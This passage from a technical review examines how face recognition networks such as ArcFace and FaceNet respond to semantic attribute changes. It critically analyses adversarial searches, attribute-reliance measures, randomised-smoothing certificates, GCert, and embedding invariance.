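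FAB's changes are also large enough to make entanglement a serious problem, so a direction meant to change one attribute changes others too. Pérez and colleagues warn that age ranking fourth doesn't mean the networks ignore it, because the ranking only compares the five attributes with one another. It also doesn't measure reliance on face shape, which isn't one of the five.

Even the true smallest change would not measure reliance, because the energy in an attribute doesn't show whether the network was using that attribute to tell two people apart. Suppose neither Alice nor Becky wears glasses, and FAB makes the network match Alice to Becky with a change whose energy is mostly in glasses. The network can't have been using glasses to tell the two women apart. But if Becky looks more masculine than Alice, and making Alice look more masculine produces the match, the network may well have been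 using that difference.

### What one attribute can do alone

Pérez and colleagues also ran FAB on one attribute at a time and recorded the average perturbation size needed to change the network's answer. They expressed each size as a multiple of that attribute's budget, so multiplying by the budget gives the latent distance. On ArcFace, this distance is $28.9\times0.2=5.78$ for gender and $3.4\times0.5=1.70$ for pose.

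| Only attribute changed | ArcFace, budgets | ArcFace, latent | FaceNet (CASIA), budgets | FaceNet (CASIA), latent | FaceNet (VGGFace2), budgets | FaceNet (VGGFace2), latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 3.4 | 1.70 | 3.2 | 1.60 | 3.1 | 1.55 |
| Smile | 4.3 | 3.44 | 3.4 | 2.72 | 3.0 | 2.40 |
| Eyeglasses | 5.1 | 2.55 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 4.2 | 2.10 |
| Age | 5.5 | 2.75 | 5.2 | 2.60 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
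| Gender | 28.9 | 5.78 | 13.0 | 2.60 | 10.8 | 2.16 |

Changing smile is the second easiest way to change ArcFace's prediction when measured by budget, but it drops to fourth, behind eyeglasses and age, when measured by latent distance. Converting budgets to latent distance changes the comparison even more for the FaceNets. Gender looks three or four times as hard to exploit as smile when measured by budget, but it takes slightly less latent distance. On the VGGFace2 FaceNet, every attribute except pose needs a latent distance between 2.10 and 2.40.

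Measuring in either budgets or latent distance can bias the comparison between attributes, because the budgets were judged by eye and latent distance doesn't track visible change. Only pose keeps the same rank under both measures, although it nearly ties with smile on the VGGFace2 FaceNet when measured in budgets. The pose result is also the hardest to trust because of the artefacts.

Gender has the largest share of energy in the joint search and the largest size in the single-attribute search, but these results have opposite meanings. Pérez and colleagues take a large share of energy in the joint search as a sign of reliance, whereas a large size in the single-attribute search means that the network kept its answer despite a very large change.

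The single-attribute sizes can also predict what the joint search should have found. If the border is flat and $d_i$ is the size needed for attribute $i$ alone, the smallest combined change has size

$$d=\left(\sum_{i=1}^5\frac{1}{d_i^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

and attribute $i$ receives a share $d^2/d_i^2$ of the energy. For ArcFace this gives a size of 2.17, whereas the joint search averaged 3.17. The predicted shares are 41% for pose, 25% for smile, 18% for eyeglasses, 16% for age and less than 1% for gender. The joint search reversed much of this order, with gender first and smile last. Borders are not flat and the calculation uses averages, so the exact shares mean little. But a search that could combine all five attributes should have improved more on pose alone, which needed only 3.4.

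These sizes also seem to conflict with the finding that changing glasses causes the most failures. Within the budgets, ArcFace failed on 4.4% of faces when only glasses changed and on 0.6% when only pose changed, yet the average change needed to cause a failure is smaller for pose. Both results can hold if a small change to glasses is enough to make recognition fail for a few faces, but most faces need a large one. FAB's errors could also be larger for glasses.

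Pérez and colleagues write that the single-attribute results share few similarities with the joint ranking and are not reliable for analysing the networks. They don't know why FAB failed to find smaller changes of gender, and the faces it produced look remarkably different from the originals. Changing the smile alone changed the answer only when the mouth was extremely open or tightly closed. They still think searches like FAB can help diagnose a network by revealing unexpected behaviour, although people might make some of the same mistakes.

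### What would measure reliance

A network can benefit from relying on an attribute only if the attribute helps to tell people apart. In *MAAD-Face* (2020), a large collection of attribute labels for face photographs, gender was the most informative label for deciding whether two pictures show the same person. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) reached 85.31% accuracy on this task using labels alone, and 79.81% using only hair labels. These figures show what information is available, but not whether a network uses it.

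To measure reliance on glasses, a tester could edit a large set of photographs so that glasses carry no information about identity, then count both missed matches and false matches. False matches matter because a network that uses glasses to identify people should give two strangers a higher similarity score when they wear the same frames. The tester should compare this score with the score for strangers wearing different frames that cover the same area, since any frames could make two faces look more alike by hiding their eyes.

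Gender is harder to test because it is correlated with jaw shape, hair and many other features, so swapping it freely between people creates combinations that rarely occur. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) describes *conditional reliance*, which swaps values only between cases that match on every other variable. This measures what an attribute adds beyond the other variables, but it works poorly when there are many variables and few matching cases, as there would be with faces. The paper also defines a worst-case version, which gives everyone the single value that raises the average loss most. An adversarial search differs from this because it picks the worst value for each face separately.

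Another approach removes an attribute from the embedding and then tests matching directly. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) did this for gender with an ArcFace network. Their method compresses the embedding's 512 numbers into fewer and adjusts the compression until a classifier can barely predict gender from the result. They then trained new classifiers on the compressed embeddings, because a new classifier may still detect gender when the one used during training cannot. The table shows how many same-person pairs still match when one in a thousand pairs of strangers matches by mistake. A classifier guessing gender at random would be right 50% of the time.

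| Embedding | Numbers kept | Same-person pairs matched | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 512 | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| Standard compression, no labels | 42 | 92.0% | 70.7% |
| Trained compression, no penalty on gender | 42 | 93.2% | 66.6% |
| TEMPER, weak penalty | 42 | 92.1% | 54.5% |
| TEMPER, strong penalty | 42 | 81.0% | 51.7% |

When the embedding was compressed to 42 numbers, the weak penalty removed most of the remaining gender information and lowered matching accuracy by about one percentage point compared with the trained compression. Matching therefore depended little on that information. This doesn't show how much matching with the full embedding relies on gender, because compression had already removed some gender information along with much other information.

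The sharp drop under the strong penalty is not clear evidence of reliance either, because Öztürk and colleagues prove that removing gender information completely must make identification worse. If an embedding reveals that a picture shows Alice, anyone who knows her can also tell her gender from it. Hiding her gender completely therefore means hiding some of what identifies her, whichever cues the network used.

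Evidence from commercial systems is less direct. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) analyzes only the similarity scores from five commercial algorithms. All five gave strangers of the same gender and race higher scores than strangers who differed in both. The researchers averaged the scores for every pair among 333 people, split the resulting table into 333 independent patterns of variation, and looked for patterns that grouped people by gender and race. On average, 14 did. The grouping accounted for 10% of the variation in scores, compared with less than 2% for a commercial iris recognition algorithm.

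When Howard and colleagues rebuilt the scores without those patterns, same-person and different-person scores moved closer together, though they stayed well apart for some algorithms. The algorithms appear to use some information linked to gender and race, but the experiment can't separate the effects of gender from those of race. It probably also overstates how much separation between scores the algorithms would lose by ignoring both. The discarded patterns held about 38% of the variation in scores, nearly four times as much as grouping people by gender and race explained, so most of the variation removed was among people of the same gender and race.

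## What a certificate proves about the faces a network treats as one person

A *certificate* is a proof that a network's answer stays the same for every change in a particular set, called the *certified region*. It can therefore rule out damaging changes within that region, which a search cannot do. Pérez and colleagues computed certified regions for smoothed versions of ArcFace and the two FaceNets. They argue that such regions formally describe what a network may treat as a face's identity.

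*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides certification methods into exact and conservative ones. An exact method determines whether any change to an input within a given distance alters the network's answer. A conservative method either proves that no such change exists or is inconclusive, and it may be inconclusive even when the input is safe. In 2019 no exact method worked on networks that compute more than about 100,000 intermediate values, far fewer than a modern face recognition network computes. Pérez and colleagues therefore used a conservative method, *randomised smoothing*.

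### Averaging over random variants

Randomised smoothing replaces the network's single answer with a vote. Start from the latent code that produces Alice's face and add a random amount to each of the five attributes. The amounts come from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. StyleGAN draws the resulting face, the network finds its best match in the gallery, and that match counts as one vote. After many repetitions, the *smoothed classifier* returns the person with the most votes. In symbols, the vote shares are

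$$g(w,p)=\mathbb E_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)}\Big[F\big(w+V^\top(p+\varepsilon)\big)\Big]$$

Here $F$ is the generator followed by the network, $V$ holds the five attribute directions, and $p$ is any deliberate change to the attributes (zero for the original face). The random amounts are $\varepsilon$, and the matrix $\Sigma$ sets how widely each attribute varies.

Voting helps because two similar faces have mostly the same random variants. The original network can switch abruptly from Alice to Becky as a face crosses a border, but the vote shares change gradually. If Alice has a large lead, a small change can't remove it. Suppose she wins a share $p_A$ of the votes and her closest rival wins $p_B$. The proposition that Pérez and colleagues use guarantees that the smoothed classifier still answers "Alice" after any change $\delta$ that satisfies

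$$\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\ \le\ \tfrac12\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 99% becomes 2.33. If every attribute gets the same amount of noise, the certified region is a ball with radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

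With $p_A=0.99$, $p_B=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.25$, the radius is $0.125\times(2.33+2.33)=0.58$. Changing pose and smile by 0.4 each gives a distance of 0.57, so the certificate covers it. The table shows how the radius depends on the vote when all the other votes go to one rival.

| Alice's share of the votes | $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ | Radius when $\sigma=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.17 |
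| 90% | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 0.77 |

For a given vote, more noise gives a larger radius, but it also makes the correct class less likely to win. When Cohen and colleagues smoothed classifiers of everyday photographs, raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1 lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

### Why the guarantee holds

Cohen and colleagues sketch their proof for a classifier with only two possible answers. Suppose someone moves the face by $\delta$, and all we know about the network is that Alice won a share $p_A$ of the votes around the original face. We then ask which network with that vote share would do worst after the move. It is one whose errors all lie on the side toward which the face is moving, behind a flat border at right angles to $\delta$. For the vote share to be $p_A$, this border must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away from the original face. Moving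 the face brings it closer to the border, and Alice's share falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

Her vote share stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For every other network that starts with the same vote share, her share stays at least as high, so the guarantee holds for all of them. The proof makes no assumption about how the network works, so it still applies to a network with 100 layers and a face generator in front of it.

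Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the largest anyone can certify from the vote shares alone, because for any larger change, some network with the same shares would give a different answer.

Their noise altered pixels, and two later results extended the method to facial attributes. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) applied the noise to the settings of a transformation, such as the angle through which a picture rotates, so that a certificate covers a range of angles. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of objects, the smoothed classifier correctly identified 91.8% of pictures with a guarantee that no rotation of up to 10 degrees would change the classification, compared with 21.8% for an earlier method. The five numbers in $\delta$ are settings of the same kind.

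Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, allowed a different amount of noise for each setting, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid. They proved that when the settings change by $\delta$, the value $\Phi^{-1}$ of any vote share changes by at most $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$. Alice's value can fall by that amount while her rival's rises by as much, so the gap between them shrinks by at most twice that amount, which is why the proposition has a factor of one half.

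Pérez and colleagues prove their proposition by combining these two results. They also give an alternative version that treats the whole latent code as the input, but it requires $V$ to have an inverse. In their experiment $V$ has 5 rows and 512 columns, so it has no inverse and the alternative does not apply. The main proposition does not need an inverse because its input is the five attribute changes.

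### How sampling limits the radius

A computer can't generate every variant of a face, so it estimates the vote share from a sample. In the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, a small sample identifies the likely winner, and a larger, fresh sample measures that person's share. The procedure then uses a lower bound on the share instead of the measured value. Pérez and colleagues used 100 variants for the first sample and 10,000 for the second, with a probability of error, $\alpha$, of at most 0.001. If 9,500 of the 10,000 variants match Alice, the lower bound is about 94.3%. With $\sigma=0.25$, this gives a certified radius of 0.40, compared with 0.41 for the measured share of 95%.

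This caution puts a ceiling on the radius. Even if all 10,000 variants match Alice, her true share could be slightly below 100%. If it were $q$, the chance of 10,000 matches in a row would be $q^{10{,}000}$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives the lower bound and the largest possible radius:

$$q=0.001^{1/10{,}000}\approx0.9993,\qquad R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.9993)\approx3.2\,\sigma$$

A constant network would get the same certified radius of 3.2σ, although its true radius is infinite. More sampling raises this ceiling only slowly, from about 2.5σ with 1,000 variants to 3.8σ with 100,000.

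The procedure also sets $p_B$ to $1-p_A$, as if every vote Alice lost went to the same rival. In a gallery of 100,000 people, the lost votes may be spread over many strangers. Suppose Alice gets 45% of the votes and nobody else gets more than 5%. The proposition would give her a radius of 0.76σ, but the procedure gives no certificate because she has no majority. Pérez and colleagues describe sampling only for $p_A$, which suggests they used this shortcut. If so, some of their radii are smaller than the proposition allows.

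### Certified radii for ArcFace and FaceNet

Pérez and colleagues certified 500 of their generated people. In one set of tests, they applied equal noise to every attribute, with $\sigma$ set to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. In the other, they scaled the noise to each attribute's budget, using $\Sigma=sM^{-1}$ with six values of $s$ from 0.25 to 2.5. Each attribute's standard deviation was then $\sqrt s$ times its budget, which gives the certified ellipsoid the same proportions as the identity-preserving region.

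An ellipsoid has no single radius, so they used the radius of a ball with the same volume, a measure from Eiras and colleagues. The table shows averages of this radius, which is set to zero for any face the smoothed classifier gets wrong.

| Network | Average radius, equal noise | Average volume-equivalent radius, budget-shaped noise |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| FaceNet, CASIA-WebFace | 0.58 | 0.49 |
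| FaceNet, VGGFace2 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The networks come out in the same order as in the searches for damaging changes. To compare these figures with the identity-preserving region, we can convert the region to a ball in the same way:

$$(0.5\times0.5\times0.2\times0.8\times0.5)^{1/5}=0.02^{1/5}\approx0.457$$

Five of the six averages are larger than 0.457, but with equal noise, a ball can have the same volume as the region without covering it. A ball of radius 0.457 extends to more than twice the budget for gender but stops well short of the budget for smile, which is 0.8. The smile budget is the region's longest half-axis, so the ball needs a radius of 0.8 to contain the whole region, and none of the averages reaches that. The two smallest noise levels could not have produced such a ball for any network, because sampling caps the radius at 0.32 when $\sigma=0.1$ and at just under 0.80 when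 $\sigma=0.25$.

With budget-shaped noise, the certified ellipsoid has the same proportions as the identity-preserving region, so a volume-equivalent radius of 0.457 means that the certificate covers exactly that region. ArcFace's average ellipsoid extends about 1.22 times as far as the region in every direction, and those of the two FaceNets extend 1.07 and 0.96 times as far. But ArcFace's average radius of 0.56 could come from half the faces having a radius of 1.12 and the other half having no certificate. Pérez and colleagues describe the share of faces certified over the whole region as remarkably low.

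They suggest that budget-shaped noise gave smaller averages because its shape was a poor choice. This is plausible, since Eiras and colleagues warn that a fixed uneven noise can do much worse than equal noise. The range of noise levels could also have contributed, because more noise gives a larger radius for the same vote. Measured by volume, the largest budget-shaped noise corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.72, while the largest equal noise had one of 1.

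The published figures use the best certificates across all noise levels. Each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier, so no single classifier has all the certificates behind an average. Eiras and colleagues explain that when the noise depends on the input, two overlapping certified regions could belong to classifiers that give different answers, and a face in the overlap would then have two contradictory guarantees. They prevent this by storing every certified region and checking each new region against them, which takes extra memory and time.

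### Whether the region describes identity

The certified region is part of what the smoothed classifier identifies as Alice, so it has some connection to how the network represents identity. Pérez and colleagues go further and present it as a formal description of how far a face's attributes can vary without changing the output. If so, its proportions should show which attributes the network tolerates changes in. The next table shows the largest certified change in each attribute when the others are held fixed, for a face with ArcFace's average radius.

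| Attribute | Budget | Limit with equal noise | Limit with budget-shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Age | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Gender | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Smile | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

In the equal-noise column, ArcFace tolerates as much change in gender as in smile. In the last column, it tolerates four times as much change in smile. The difference comes entirely from the noise that the experimenters chose. Both columns also give eyeglasses the same limit as pose and age, although the searches found that ArcFace was more sensitive to eyeglasses. The vote determines only the size of the region, because the choice of noise has already fixed its shape.

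A tester could instead fit the shape of the certified region to the network. Eiras and colleagues adjust the noise for each input to maximize the certified volume, while still covering the best ball that equal noise can certify. With one set of CIFAR-10 classifiers, this raised the average volume-equivalent radius from 1.12 to 1.77. For faces, the fitted noise would be wide for attributes that rarely affect the network's answer and narrow for those that often do. The region's proportions would partly reflect the network, but they would also depend on the units in which StyleGAN's latent space measures each attribute.

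The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, not the network itself. Suppose ArcFace fails on 10% of the variants of Alice's face, with the failures spread evenly among them. Anywhere in the certified region, 90% of the votes still go to Alice, so the smoothed classifier always recognises her. But ArcFace still fails on a tenth of the faces in that region, so the certificate would not protect a phone or airport gate that runs ArcFace alone.

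An operator would have to run the smoothed version to get that protection. Voting can be fast, since Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds to classify a photograph with 100 variants. But the semantic version also needs a latent code that reproduces each new photograph, and methods for finding one are imperfect. The certificate covers only faces that StyleGAN can generate by moving a given code along five directions, which almost certainly excludes a photograph that Alice takes tomorrow in different light and with a new haircut.

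The gallery also matters, because a new colleague who resembles Alice can take some of her votes. An identification certificate is therefore valid only for the gallery in which the tester computed it, a weakness that a verification certificate would not have.

Finally, an answer can stay constant and still be wrong. A program that labels every picture "Alice" has an unlimited certified region around Alice's face, but that region is a poor account of who Alice is. Certified accuracy guards against this by counting only faces that the classifier labels correctly before they are altered. It doesn't check whether the label is still correct for the altered faces, which human judges must decide.

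### Noise that reaches other people's faces

Another difficulty is that certifying a region requires noise that reaches outside it, so some of the votes are on faces changed by more than the budgets allow. Pérez and colleagues don't calculate how many, but the number can be calculated from their formula for budget-shaped noise. The columns on the right show how many variants the network must match to Alice to certify the whole identity-preserving region, assuming it matches all the others to one other person.

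| $s$ | Variants inside the region | Share of all variants it must match | Share of outside variants it must match, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 45% | 97.7% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 92.1% | 91% |
| 1 | 4% | 84.1% | 84% |
| 2.5 | 0.5% | 73.6% | 74% |

At every noise level, more than half the votes come from faces outside the region. With $s=0.25$, most of these faces are only just outside, and fewer than 1% have changed by more than twice the allowed amount. With $s=2.5$, about 90% have changed that much. Many of those faces may show someone other than Alice, and a network loses votes when it correctly does not match them to her.

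Equal noise has the same problem. With $\sigma=0.5$, the typical variant has a size of about 3.1, on a scale where the region ends at 1. So a network could recognise Alice perfectly throughout the identity-preserving region, reject every face beyond it, and still get no certificate. Less noise would help only up to a point, because covering the region would then require an almost unanimous vote and far more samples.

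### What follows from a missing certificate

Pérez and colleagues' certification method is conservative, so it can fail to certify a face that no change in the region would affect. The low certified accuracy therefore doesn't justify their inference that stronger attacks could fool the networks, or their claim that the networks are "extremely vulnerable" to simple semantic changes.

The network with evenly scattered failures shows how large the gap can be. Its smoothed version never changes its answer, but a 90% vote certifies it only to 1.28σ. Beyond that distance, the tightness result of Cohen and colleagues guarantees only that some network with the same vote shares would fail, not necessarily the one under test. The sampling ceiling, the shortcut for $p_B$ and the votes from other people's faces can all reduce certified accuracy further, though none of them is a weakness in the network.

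Training probably contributed too. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy pictures, because a network that has never seen the noise often misclassifies the variants. Alfarra and colleagues trained on deformed pictures. Pérez and colleagues used existing networks without retraining them, and they say the result is unsurprising because ordinary training doesn't prepare a network for such attacks.

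For a single classifier, certified accuracy is a lower limit on the share of faces it classifies correctly under every allowed change, and robust accuracy (the share still classified correctly after a search for harmful changes) is an upper limit. The published numbers don't give both limits for the same classifier, because the searches attacked the original networks and the certificates apply to smoothed ones. Searching for changes that break the smoothed classifiers would supply the missing upper limit. Cohen and colleagues ran such a search on a smoothed classifier of everyday photographs to find out how far beyond the certified radius its answers held.

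The networks may well be vulnerable, but the evidence for that comes from the searches, and the certificates add nothing to it.

### Proof along one direction at a time

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, certify the original network without random sampling. Their tool, GCert, also changes an image by moving its latent code in a generator's latent space. It moves the code in one direction at a time, so the possible codes form a straight line from the original to the most heavily altered one.

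A straight line is easy to follow through many neural networks. A common building block, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose a ReLU receives $2t-1$ as a face moves along the line from $t=0$ to $t=1$. Its output is zero until $t=0.5$ and then rises steadily, so the line has one bend. Each layer can add bends, but the path stays straight between them, so the line is a chain of straight pieces by the last layer. A computer can calculate where every bend lies.

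It is then enough to check the ends of each piece. Suppose the network's output along one piece is $e(t)$, before scaling to length one, and the stored embeddings of Alice and Becky are $a$ and $b$. Alice is the better match whenever

$$e(t)^\top(a-b)>0$$

Scaling doesn't affect this comparison, because it divides both similarities by the same number. Along a straight piece, the left side changes at a constant rate, so if it is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere between them. With a fixed number of layers, the computation needed to follow a line grows only polynomially with the width of the network, while for a region with many dimensions it grows exponentially.

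When this exact version of the method fails to certify a line, the line contains a damaging change. In a test on handwritten digits, Yuan and colleagues could therefore measure how far each network's answer held. One network tolerated rotations of 72 degrees on average, and the same design tolerated 90 degrees after training on rotated, shifted and resized digits. Randomised smoothing can't provide such measurements because its radius is only a lower limit.

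The proof depends on the generator. Moving the latent code in one direction should change only one attribute, and the picture should change smoothly along the way. To find separate directions, Yuan and colleagues analyse how small movements of the latent code alter the picture, and choose movements at right angles to one another. For a local change such as closing the eyes, they remove the part of the movement that would alter the rest of the face. To make changes smooth, they retrain the generator with a penalty that keeps the picture at an intermediate point close to a blend of the pictures at the two ends.

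Smoothness could be tested for shifts, rotations and similar changes, and all 10,000 checks succeeded. Facial attributes have no comparable measurement, so the evidence for them is mainly visual. If a direction for glasses also changes apparent age, as entangled StyleGAN directions can, the proof is still valid for the line, but the line doesn't isolate glasses.

For face recognition, they took 100 pairs of 64 by 64 pixel celebrity photographs and altered one photograph in each pair. The network estimates the probability that both photographs show the same person. They used a version of the method that calculates limits on the share of changes that leave the network's answer the same.

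| Change to one photograph | Share of changes that keep the answer |
|---|---|
| Direction the face is turned | 97.6% to 100% |
| Hair colour | 95.0% to 98.1% |
| Size of the nose | 90.3% to 95.2% |
| Eyes opened or closed, or glasses added | 60.3% to 69.7% |

Changes around the eyes altered the network's answer far more often than the other changes did. This agrees with the high rank of eyeglasses in the searches of Pérez and colleagues, which used a different network, generator and method. The support is limited because the last row combines glasses with closed eyes, and changes in nose size and hair colour can't be measured in a common unit. The percentages also measure whether the network's answer stays the same, regardless of whether it is correct. If the network originally judged a pair to show two people, a change counts as harmless when that judgement stays the same.

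Because each certificate follows a single line, separate certificates for glasses and pose would not rule out the many failures that occur only when several attributes change together. Picture size is another obstacle, because the certification tools of the time could not handle the 256 by 256 pixel faces that Yuan and colleagues also altered with StyleGAN.

### Certificates for the embedding itself

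Pérez and colleagues certify the network as a classifier that names the person in a picture. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, smooth the embedding instead. They developed the method for classifiers that must recognise new categories from one or a few examples, as a face recognition system must when somebody enrols. They tested it with pixel noise on pictures of birds and everyday objects, not on faces.

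The smoothed embedding $g(x)$ is the average of the network's embeddings for many noisy copies of a picture $x$. The system then finds the stored vector closest to this average. Pautov and colleagues proved that if every individual embedding has length one, the average can't move quickly:

$$\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert\ \le\ L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,\qquad L=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\approx\frac{0.8}{\sigma}$$

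Next they measure how far the average embedding is from the border between the two closest stored vectors, $c_1$ and $c_2$. The border runs halfway between them, and ordinary geometry gives the distance to it and the certified radius:

$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert c_2-g(x)\rVert^2-\lVert c_1-g(x)\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert c_2-c_1\rVert},\qquad r=\frac{\gamma}{L}$$

The paper's formula has $\lVert c_2-c_1\rVert^2$ in the denominator, which appears to be a mistake. The mistake would matter for people who look alike, because the formula overstates the distance to the border when two stored vectors are less than 1 apart.

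Suppose the stored embeddings of Alice and Becky are at right angles, as those of strangers usually are. If the average embedding has a dot product of 0.6 with Alice's and 0.2 with Becky's, the distance to the border is 0.28 and the certified radius is 0.35σ. Even if the embedding of every noisy copy matched Alice's stored embedding exactly, the radius would be only 0.89σ, whereas voting can certify up to 3.2σ with 10,000 samples. But averaging embeddings can produce a certificate even when no person has a majority of the votes, as long as the average is clearly closer to Alice than to anyone else.

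The distances are estimated from finite samples, and random error in a sample's average makes its squared distance from a stored vector too large on average. Pautov and colleagues avoid this bias by drawing two independent samples, subtracting the stored vector from each sample's average, and taking the dot product of the results. Because the two samples' errors are unrelated, their effect on the dot product averages to zero.

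The proof requires only that the embeddings have length one, so it would also hold if the noise altered a generated face's age or glasses instead of its pixels. With $\sigma=0.25$, an attribute change of 0.1 could then move the average embedding by at most 0.32. Because $L$ depends only on the noise, this limit is the same however strongly glasses affect a network's embeddings. A tester therefore has to measure how far a particular network's embedding moves when someone puts on glasses.

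## Which attributes the embedding is invariant to

A network is *invariant* to an attribute if identity-preserving changes to it leave the embedding nearly the same. To decide what counts as "nearly", Leroy and colleagues compare the movement with $\bar d$, the average distance between pictures of one person, and require every such change $t$ to satisfy

$$d\big(f(t(x)),f(x)\big)<\delta\,\bar d$$

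Here $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, and the tester chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. For the 50-layer ArcFace network, $\bar d$ was 0.290, so $\delta=0.5$ lets the embedding move by up to 0.145. In the photographs that Spetlik and colleagues collected, taking off glasses moved ArcFace's embedding by 0.13 on average. A change of that size would pass with $\delta=0.5$ and fail with $\delta=0.4$.

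An invariant embedding is a stronger property than a constant match result. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) prove in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* that a network's output stays constant if its internal features do, but that the features can change while the output stays constant. If adding glasses to a photo of Alice leaves its embedding unchanged, the glasses can't change the match result in any gallery or at any threshold. But the embedding can also move a long way within Alice's decision region without affecting the match, and a search for failed matches would miss that movement.

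Leroy and colleagues test whether different people's faces lie closer together in the embedding when they share an attribute, and how the embedding of one person's face moves as an attribute changes.

### How attributes arrange different people

Training rewards a network for separating the embeddings of different people, but not for placing any two people's embeddings close together. If attributes did not affect where embeddings lie, the embeddings of two men would typically be as far apart as those of a man and a woman.

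To test this, Leroy and colleagues used five networks and CelebA, whose labels record the presence or absence of 40 attributes. They kept about 55,000 pictures of 1,965 people. For each attribute, they drew two equally large groups of faces, such as faces with and without glasses, with at most one picture per person in each group. They then compared the distances within a group with the distances between the groups, using the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*:

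$$KS=\max_s\big|F_{\text{same}}(s)-F_{\text{different}}(s)\big|$$

$F_{\text{same}}(s)$ is the share of same-group pairs that are closer than $s$, and $F_{\text{different}}(s)$ is the share for pairs from different groups. If 40% of same-group pairs and 30% of different-group pairs are closer than 0.95, the gap at that distance is 0.10. The statistic is the largest gap over all values of $s$. It ranges from 0, when the attribute makes no difference to distances, to 1, when the two sets of distances don't overlap.

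The difference was statistically significant at the 0.001 level for a large majority of the attributes. These p-values are probably too small, because the test assumes independent measurements but each picture contributes to many distances. The size of the statistic, which is more informative, was well below 1 for every attribute, so no attribute divides faces into separate clusters as identity does.

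This seems to conflict with their finding that men and women occupied clearly different regions when they flattened the embeddings of FaceNet and ArcFace into two-dimensional maps. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose gender shifts each embedding by +0.1 or −0.1 along a single direction, and all other differences are random. In 512 dimensions, the random part along any one direction is typically $1/\sqrt{512}\approx0.044$, so a flat boundary would separate men from women with about 99% accuracy. But the shift raises or lowers the cosine between two faces by only $0.1\times0.1=0.01$, which is small compared with the random variation of 0.044, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would be only about 0.18.

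Leroy and colleagues then asked which attributes affect the arrangement most. For each person, they measured how much an attribute varies between pictures, using the *entropy* of its labels:

$$H=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the person's pictures that have the attribute. A man who wears glasses in all or none of his pictures has an entropy of 0. The entropy is 0.47 if he wears them in 3 of 30 pictures, and 1 if he wears them in half. Averaged over people, the entropy was low for "male" and "bald" and high for "smiling" and "mouth slightly open".

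Attributes with low entropy tended to have high Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics. The Spearman correlation, which is −1 when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, was −0.57 for the 50-layer ArcFace, −0.61 for SphereFaceR, −0.62 for the 18-layer ArcFace, −0.63 for FaceNet and −0.66 for AdaFace. Attributes that rarely change within a person therefore tend to have the most influence on how the embedding arranges people. This is plausible because the training formulas penalise an attribute's effect when it separates pictures of the same person.

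However, low entropy can also mean that an attribute is rare. If everyone wore a certain hat in one picture out of 50, the hat would not help identify anyone, but its entropy would be only 0.14. Attributes are also correlated. Most bald people are men, so bald faces could lie close together because of gender rather than baldness.

FaceNet had larger statistics than ArcFace for most attributes, but the two networks ranked the attributes similarly. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, offer a possible reason. When they compared ArcFace embeddings directly with AdaFace embeddings of the LFW photographs, they found the right person 0.2% of the time. Centring the embeddings and rotating one set to fit the other raised this to 99.6%, on people they had not used to find the rotation. Rotating a set of embeddings doesn't change the distances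 between them, so ArcFace and AdaFace must arrange people in much the same way.

The match was weaker for AdaFace and KPRPE, a transformer. With a rotation, identification reached 98.8% on LFW but only 78.0% on a set of frontal photographs. Identification also only requires the right person to be the closest match, so a rotation can succeed even if the networks differ in how far each attribute moves a face.

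### An earlier map of gender, identity, lighting and viewpoint

In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) found an orderly arrangement of faces inside a face recognition network. They rendered laser scans of 70 men and 70 women from five viewpoints, from frontal to 60 degrees, under two kinds of lighting, which gave 1,400 pictures. They then mapped the 101-layer network's embeddings of these pictures in two dimensions.

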